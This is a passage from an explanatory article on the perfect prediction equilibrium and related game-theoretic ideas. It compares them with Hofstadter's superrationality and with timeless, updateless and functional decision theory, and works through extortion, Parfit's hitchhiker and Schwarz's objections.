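In the paper's shortcut, the player at each node finds the branch with her highest remaining payoff, then keeps only the outcomes in that branch that are better for her than anything in the other branches. In the Γ-game, Peter's best payoff is 5 on the right and 1 on the left, so he goes right and discards the outcome there that gives him 0. The procedure gives the first player a lot of power, because she always ends up with more than the best payoff on any branch she rejected.

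### Who gains and who loses

The PPE is Pareto-optimal, but it can leave one player worse off than the subgame perfect equilibrium does. In the Γ-game, backward induction gives (4, 1), because Mary expects Peter to take the 5 if she lets him choose, so she settles for 1. The PPE of (3, 2) is better for her and worse for him.

Fourny and colleagues also examine every game in which Peter either stops or lets Mary choose between two outcomes. Ranking each player's payoffs from 0 to 2 gives 18 such games. The two equilibria agree in 15 of them and differ in these three:

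| Peter stops (subgame perfect) | Mary takes her preferred option | Mary takes her other option (PPE) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |

The top row is the assurance game with renumbered payoffs, and both players gain from the PPE there. In the other two games, Peter gains and Mary gets her worst outcome.

The game in the bottom row could describe extortion. Peter can leave Mary alone or demand money, and if he demands it, Mary can refuse or pay. Refusing would hurt her, but less than paying would. By standard reasoning, she would refuse, so Peter leaves her alone. In the PPE, Peter preempts refusal, because if he had foreseen it, he would have made no demand. So he demands the money, and she pays.

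This result is hard to defend for both one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer who receives the demand refuses, because refusing is worth 1 and paying is worth 0. A one-boxer can reason that if she were going to refuse, Peter would have foreseen it and left her alone, which is worth 2 to her, so she should refuse as well. To reach the PPE, Mary must take Peter's demand as given and consider only the replies that are consistent with his foresight. But in projected time she is supposed to let the past vary with her choice.

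The paper compares its players to the leader in a Stackelberg competition, an economic model in which a leader chooses a move knowing how a follower will react. Here, Mary is the leader, and Peter reacts to his forecast of her choice. The comparison works in the assurance game, because Mary gets 1 by cooperating and would get 0 by defecting. But a Stackelberg leader would refuse the extortion demand, so the procedure does not always give players the best result they could get by being predictable.

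### Mary's last move

The main objection to the PPE in the assurance game is that Mary still gains by defecting once Peter has trusted her. Baczyk and Fourny (2021), in *Nashian game theory is incompatible with quantum physics*, reply by applying the same proof by contradiction to the last player's choice. They argue that if Mary were going to defect, Peter would have foreseen it and she would never have had a turn. Since she does have a turn, she cooperates.

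The argument is valid, but it assumes that Peter's forecast would have been right whatever Mary chose. His trust shows only that he expected her to cooperate. If she defects, an onlooker could conclude that he was wrong. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and Mary's position is like that of the chooser. A chooser who can see the million cannot reason that it would be gone if she took both boxes.

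The argument also gives Mary no reason to prefer 1 to 2, although it lets an observer who accepts the assumptions predict that she will cooperate. On this account, she maximises her payoff over the consistent outcomes, but only one such outcome is left when she moves, so her preferences do not affect her choice.

It is also doubtful that Mary could have defected. Baczyk and Fourny propose a weak test, under which a choice is free if each option occurs in some possible history. Mary can defect only in a history where Peter predicted wrongly, or where he predicted correctly and trusted her against his own interests. If perfect prediction and rationality hold in every possible history, she defects in none of them, so her choice fails the test.

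Fourny addressed a related difficulty in 2018 for the PPE's counterpart in games with simultaneous choices. Players need to consider what would follow from moves that their own reasoning shows to be impossible. His model weakens the players' logical powers in hypothetical situations, so that they still regard more moves as possible there. He conjectures that no useful model can have players who know all the relevant facts, see every logical consequence, and are rational in every possible world. If he is right, the players cannot be perfect reasoners in every situation they must consider.

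An anonymous correspondent goes further about other prediction puzzles, and suspects that many perfect-prediction problems contradict themselves and so can never arise. The comment appears in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from MIRI, a research institute that studies decision theory. The title suggests a different view, that a good decision makes a bad outcome inconsistent. On this view, Mary should refuse Peter's demand in the extortion game, because a policy of refusing would make the demand inconsistent with his foresight. The PPE instead treats the inconsistency as a limit on what she can do.

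The LessWrong post *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* gives a simpler account, in which one should take both boxes when the choice comes, but commit beforehand to taking one if possible. By the same reasoning, Mary would want to bind herself before Peter moves, but it does not follow that she should cooperate if she is still free to choose after he has trusted her. This does not help her reach (1, 1), because the assurance game gives her no way to bind herself.

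### Fourny's defence

In *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice*, Fourny (2017) replies to several common criticisms. He starts from a textbook summary of rational choice theory, in which people have rational preferences, maximise utility, and act independently on full information. He keeps the first two assumptions and replaces independence with the assumption that people regard their actions as predictable and therefore correlated with what others did earlier. He insists that his players are as selfish as any others, though they can look selfless because they avoid moves that would have displeased earlier players. They differ from other players only in what they think would have happened if they had acted otherwise.

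He argues that this dependence on the past is less strange than it sounds, because if a later choice correlates with an earlier one, the earlier one also correlates with the later one. The 2017 note and the PPE paper both equate counterfactual correlation with statistical correlation, but Baczyk and Fourny later separate them. In their account, correlations summarise what happens within one history, while counterfactual dependence compares one history with another. The symmetry of correlation therefore cannot by itself justify Mary's reasoning.

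Fourny also claims that the PPE describes how some people behave. A baker hands over a loaf before the customer pays, and many customers pay even when nobody would punish them for leaving without paying. Standard theory, with the payoffs of the assurance game, predicts that the baker will keep the loaf. But a customer who dislikes cheating does not have those payoffs, because she prefers paying to cheating. With her actual payoffs, standard theory also predicts that she will pay.

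An experiment could separate the two explanations by having a coin toss decide whether the customer gets the loaf, so that this no longer depends on the baker's foresight. A customer with the payoffs of the assurance game who reasons as Fourny describes would then keep her money, while one who dislikes cheating would still pay. Fourny accepts that experiments should decide such questions, but his note reports none. He presents his theory as a complement to standard game theory.

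### Is belief in perfect prediction enough?

Few people would claim that players can predict one another perfectly. *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* calls the assumption "outrageously unrealistic". *Equilibria in multiagent online problems with predictions* (2024) studies agents who predict one another's pledges and compares them with the players in Newcomb's problem. It describes perfect prediction as "hardly plausible in a practical context" but analyses it as an extreme case.

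Fourny and colleagues reply that the players need only believe in perfect prediction. If they all do, each can carry out the same eliminations and arrive at the same outcome, because the procedure leaves only one. They then play towards it, which makes their forecast correct.

This explains how the players reach the outcome, but it is weaker as a defence of Mary's choice. Although Peter correctly predicts that she will cooperate, the game never tests her belief that he would have foreseen defection. If that belief is wrong, she has accepted a payoff of 1 when she could have had 2, even though both players are better off than if Peter had stopped.

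The reply also assumes that everyone shares the belief and knows that the others do. If Peter reasons as a one-boxer and wrongly thinks that Mary does too, he trusts her, she defects, and he gets −1 instead of the 0 he would have got by stopping. If Mary is a one-boxer but Peter doubts it, he stops and she gains nothing from being one. In the five-turn take-or-leave game, if Mary reasoned in the standard way and knew that Peter expected her to cooperate, she would leave the pile on turn 2 and take it on turn 4. She would get 4 instead of 3, and he would get 2 instead of 5, which is still more than the 1 that backward induction gives him.

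The theory also defines moves only on the predicted path and does not assume that players are rational anywhere else. This avoids the backward induction paradox, but it leaves players without the guidance they need when an opponent makes a mistake and departs from that path.

Other game theorists use weaker assumptions. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013), Halpern and Pass let players believe that others might notice if they switched strategies, and describe a version in which the chance of being noticed is small. In *Translucent Players* (2014), Capraro and Halpern show that such beliefs can make cooperation rational. Their equilibrium is for games in which players choose without seeing one another's moves. Mary chooses after seeing Peter's move, so he can no longer notice and react if she changes her mind.

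Fourny and colleagues suggest a use for the PPE that does not depend on anyone's view of the past. Two-boxers could calculate it and sign a contract to carry it out. In the assurance game, both players would have reason to sign, because each would get 1 instead of 0. But an enforceable contract changes the game, since Mary could no longer gain by breaking her word. In the extortion game, she would not sign, because she would get 0 from the PPE instead of 2.

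## How does it compare with superrationality and the decision theories discussed in AI alignment?

Before Dupuy's work, the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed that rational players can cooperate without a contract because their decisions are linked. He called this idea superrationality in *Scientific American* in 1983, and Fourny later extended it to a wider range of games. Researchers who study how advanced AI systems should make decisions have also developed theories that recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. These theories differ from the PPE in how they handle blackmail and unreliable predictions, and in how they explain why decisions are linked.

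### Superrationality

Hofstadter's argument applies to symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and face the same payoffs. If reasoning alone determines the right choice, all ideal reasoners in the same situation will make that choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such players will either both cooperate or both defect. Each prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so each cooperates. Neither choice causes the other, just as one pupil's correct answer to a sum does not cause another pupil's.

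This reasoning cannot settle an asymmetric game. If a seller sets a price and a buyer decides how much to order, they cannot make "the same choice", however similarly they reason.

### The perfectly transparent equilibrium

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) replaces the appeal to symmetry with the assumptions that, in every possible world, players are rational and know one another's strategies. So if a player had chosen differently, everyone would have known it and would still have acted rationally. The perfectly transparent equilibrium (PTE) is the outcome, if there is one, that is consistent with these assumptions. It applies to games in which players choose at the same time, do not randomise and are never indifferent between two outcomes.

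To find it, Fourny first works out each player's guarantee, the highest payoff she can secure whatever the others do. He removes every outcome that gives some player less than her guarantee. Then he recalculates the guarantees from the outcomes that remain, and repeats. Here is a prisoner's dilemma, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
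| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets at least 1, while one who cooperates might get 0, so each player can guarantee 1. This rules out (0, 3) and (3, 0), because a player who foresaw getting 0 would have defected. In the outcomes that remain, cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 1, so each player can now guarantee 2. This rules out (1, 1) and leaves mutual cooperation.

The second round is the controversial one. The row player now counts on getting 2 from cooperating because the first round eliminated (0, 3). But it did so because he would not knowingly accept 0, even though the column player would gladly accept 3. He is using his own rationality to rule out her defection, which makes sense only if his choice and her forecast of it must match in every case he considers.

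The procedure does not need symmetry, as another of Fourny's games shows:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 5, 6 | 7, 0 | 8, 5 |
| Middle | 4, 4 | 6, 8 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 2, 3 | 3, 1 | 0, 7 |

The row player can guarantee 5 by choosing the top row, and the column player can guarantee 3 by choosing the left column. Only (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6) give both players at least that much. When only these outcomes are considered, the players can guarantee 6 and 8, which leaves only (6, 8). Standard theory predicts (5, 6), because the top row is the row player's best reply to every column. Both players do better in the PTE, although the row player could get 7 by switching to the top row.

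A game has at most one PTE. While two or more outcomes remain, some player can still choose between strategies that lead to different payoffs, so her new guarantee removes at least one outcome. The PTE is also Pareto-optimal. An outcome that was better for everyone would have met every guarantee that the PTE met, so it would also have survived, which contradicts uniqueness.

Unlike the PPE, the PTE does not always exist. Of more than 204 million random games with three strategies for each of two players, about two-thirds had a PTE. The game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, has none. Each driver gets 0 if both go straight and 2 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Swerving guarantees at least 1, which eliminates the crash. Going straight then guarantees 3, but no outcome gives both drivers 3, so every outcome is eliminated.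 Under Hofstadter's superrationality, both drivers swerve. The PTE agrees with superrationality on every symmetric game that has a PTE.

In 2018, Fourny described the possible worlds behind this procedure. Whenever the players suppose that someone had acted differently, they move to a world where they can draw fewer logical conclusions, until they reach one where they rule nothing out. The rounds of elimination correspond to the same steps in reverse. In 2019, Fourny extended the PTE to games where players see some earlier moves but not others. The extended equilibrium is again Pareto-optimal and unique when it exists, and both the PPE and the original PTE are special cases. He also interprets some of these games as decisions made at different places and times, where two players count as choosing simultaneously if no signal could travel between their decisions.

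Fourny regards the reasoning behind projected time and the perfect prediction equilibrium as a third decision theory, alongside causal and evidential decision theory. Let P(A > B) be the probability that B would be true if A were. In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist sets P(one box > million) equal to the probability that the million is there. Fourny sets it to 1, and sets P(two boxes > million) to 0. The rest of the calculation is the same as in causal decision theory. Dupuy had suggested the name "counterfactual decision theory", but Fourny chose "non-Nashian" because CDT already stood for causal decision theory.

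### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

The theories from AI alignment change the same part of the calculation. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, treats a decision as the output of an abstract computation. A predictor who simulates the agent runs that computation too. When the agent asks what would happen if she took both boxes, she must assume the computation gives that output everywhere, including in the simulation, so the prediction varies with her choice. Facts that do not depend on the computation's output, such as her genes, stay fixed.

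Yudkowsky's view of time partly resembles Dupuy's. He wants decision theorists to say that a choice determines the future, instead of talking about "changing" it: "The future is already written, and we are ourselves the writers." But projected time holds the future fixed while the past varies. Yudkowsky considers past and future equally settled, since only one of each is ever real, and thinks both can depend on what the agent's computation outputs.

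Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed updateless decision theory in online posts in 2009. An updateless agent chooses a policy, a plan for what to do after each possible observation. She judges policies by the beliefs she had before observing anything, even after she learns which situation she is in. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, describes a similar approach, in which you follow the policy you would have wanted to commit to from a position that "forgets" what you now know. He is attracted to the approach but finds it very unclear which position that should be.

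Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call functional decision theory (FDT) a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, change the causal formula in two ways. They vary the output of the agent's decision function instead of her act, and they use her observation to select which output to vary instead of conditioning on the observation. Let *V* be the value of the outcome and *x* the agent's observation. The operator do() sets one variable and recalculates only what depends on it.

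- Causal decision theory picks the act *a* that maximises E[*V* | do(act = *a*), observation = *x*].
- FDT picks the *a* that maximises E[*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)], where *P* is the agent's beliefs and *G* is her map of what depends on what.

A causal reasoner and an FDT agent reason differently when they see a million in a transparent box. The causal reasoner treats the million as given and asks which act adds more. The FDT agent takes one box because she asks which answer to "What do I do when I see a million?" would lead to the best results, given that the predictor has worked out her answer too.

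| Theory | What varies with the choice | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The act and its effects | Everything else, including the prediction |
| Timeless | The output of the agent's computation wherever it runs, and what follows from it | Facts that do not depend on that output |
| Updateless | The whole policy, and what depends on it | The agent's beliefs from before she observed anything |
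| Functional | The decision function's output for a given observation, and what depends on it | Everything else |
| PPE | The choice and the other players' forecasts of it | Everyone's rationality and accuracy, and the outcomes already ruled out |

An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the smoking-gene example, because the predictor models her decision and the gene does not. Yudkowsky supports this distinction by considering what a causal reasoner would commit to in advance. She would gladly bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction, since that would cause the predictor to fill the box, but she would see no point in binding herself not to smoke, since that wouldn't change her genes.

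### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a problem with the same structure as the assurance game. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind is as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000. A causal reasoner would keep the money once she reached the city. She knows this in advance, so she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her in the desert.

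The comparison with the PPE is inferred from the rules of the two theories and is not a result from either literature. Suppose the driver most prefers to be paid, then to drive on alone, and least prefers to give a free ride. Under the PPE, the driver preempts the free ride and takes the hitchhiker to the city, and she pays. An FDT agent also pays, but she can take the driver's mistakes into account. If the driver misjudges both payers and non-payers 1% of the time, being someone who pays costs her an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, compared with 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for being someone who does not.

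FDT and the PPE can give different results when the temptation to defect is large enough. Suppose that Mary would get 200 instead of 2 by defecting in the assurance game, and that Peter is right about her 99% of the time. Cooperating is worth 0.99 to her on average, and defecting 0.01 × 200 = 2, so an FDT agent defects. In the PPE she still cooperates, because the PPE uses only the order of the payoffs and assumes that Peter is never wrong. The PPE also excludes games with chance events, which FDT handles by averaging.

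FDT does not need the other player to be a one-boxer either. If the driver believes every promise, an FDT agent who knows this keeps her $1,000, because the driver would have trusted her whatever she decided. The PPE does not allow for a driver this gullible. Fourny recognizes this problem for machines that play against each other. He suggests that an algorithm should use his reasoning only against another copy of itself and otherwise adapt, for example by imitating a standard player.

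### Blackmail

The theories disagree most sharply about threats. In the PPE of the extortion game, Mary pays Peter and gets 0, although refusing would bring her 1. An FDT agent refuses as a policy, and if Peter foresees this, he leaves her alone and she gets 2. A causal reasoner also refuses, so Mary would do better with FDT or causal decision theory than with the PPE.

The PPE rules out refusal because Peter would have foreseen it. Under FDT, the same foresight is a reason to refuse, because Peter won't make the demand if he foresees a refusal. Mary therefore benefits from being predictable under FDT, as a Stackelberg leader does.

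Under FDT, she still refuses if Peter misjudges her and makes the demand anyway, whereas the PPE does not specify what she should do off the predicted path.

### Where the dependence comes from

The PPE assumes that whatever a player chose, the other players would have forecast it correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares try to explain why a forecast would match a choice in this way. Two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function. If both happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and buying a green one in Paris would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo. Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the answers "subjunctive dependence", and they think a good predictor's forecast is linked to the agent's choice in the same way.

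Carlsmith gives the clearest case. Someone makes a perfect copy of a deterministic AI system and puts the two in distant, identical rooms. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Whatever one does, the other does too, so Carlsmith thinks it would be "totally crazy" to take the thousand. The dependence between their choices follows from how the two systems were made. Peter is not a copy of Mary, though, and his forecast might rest on her reputation, which would be the same whatever she did today.

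FDT does not fully explain the dependence either. The agent needs the map *G* before she can calculate anything, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for drawing it. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. They do give a reason why the dependence holds in some cases and fails in others, which the PPE lacks.

### Translucent players

Halpern and Pass's translucent players, who think others might notice a change of plan, can cooperate without a shared algorithm or perfect prediction. Suppose two players intend to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma above. One believes that if she switched to defecting, the other would notice with probability *q* and defect too. Switching is then worth *q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 2*q* to her, and cooperating is worth 2, so she keeps cooperating if *q* is more than 1/2.

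As Fourny explains, Halpern and Pass assume that if one player deviated, the others would still be rational, but they do not assume this of the deviating player. This blocks the controversial step in the PTE, where a player uses his own rationality to rule out the other's defection, but it also weakens the conclusion. Their method discards a strategy only when its best possible payoff is below the worst payoff of some other strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma it discards nothing, so cooperating and defecting are both allowed. Fourny thinks translucency may describe people better as long as prediction is good but still imperfect.

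### Schwarz's objections to functional decision theory

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. His main example is a person who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Under FDT, she should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since the blackmail has already happened: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. But he denies that FDT agents clearly do better, since they are blackmailed less often but anyone already being blackmailed does better by paying.

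This example does not count against the PPE. The blackmailer would rather leave the victim alone than meet a refusal, so he preempts refusal, and the victim pays, as Schwarz thinks she should. But the underlying objection, that an agent should not give up a payoff to fulfil a prediction already made, applies to Mary in the assurance game, and with more force in the extortion game. An FDT agent who accepts a loss can say that her policy usually benefits her. But when Mary pays Peter, she does worse than if she refused on the spot and worse than if she were known to refuse.

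Schwarz also objects that FDT requires agents to suppose something mathematically impossible. If a function outputs "one box" for a given input, it does so necessarily, just as 2 + 2 is 4. In mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition, so "if FDT recommended two boxes, the box would be empty" is no truer than "if FDT recommended two boxes, the box would be full". Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions and call this the theory's main drawback. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the conjecture may turn out to be necessarily true.

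The PPE faces a similar difficulty, which Fourny's possible-worlds model addresses for the PTE. FDT has no comparable model in the 2017 paper.

Another of Schwarz's examples affects only FDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values being alive. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, so under FDT he should have them. This reasoning works because father and son use the same decision function, even though the father never predicted his son's choice. The PPE links a choice only to other players' forecasts of it, so under the PPE the father's decision gives the son no reason to have children.

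### Influence

Hofstadter's superrationality is the clearest link between the two literatures. Yudkowsky writes that timeless decision theory formalises it, and Fourny presents the PTE as an extension of it. The texts otherwise show little sign of contact. The PPE paper cites Hofstadter but none of the alignment work, and Fourny's 2017 paper on the PTE does not cite Yudkowsky, Dai or Soares.

In the other direction, Yudkowsky's 2010 reference list does not include Dupuy, whose paper on Newcomb's problem had appeared 18 years earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares's list of people who explored ideas reminiscent of FDT includes Spohn, Dai, Christopher Meacham, Gary Drescher, David Gauthier and Yudkowsky himself, but not Dupuy. The two groups may therefore have worked independently, although missing citations cannot prove that neither knew of the other.
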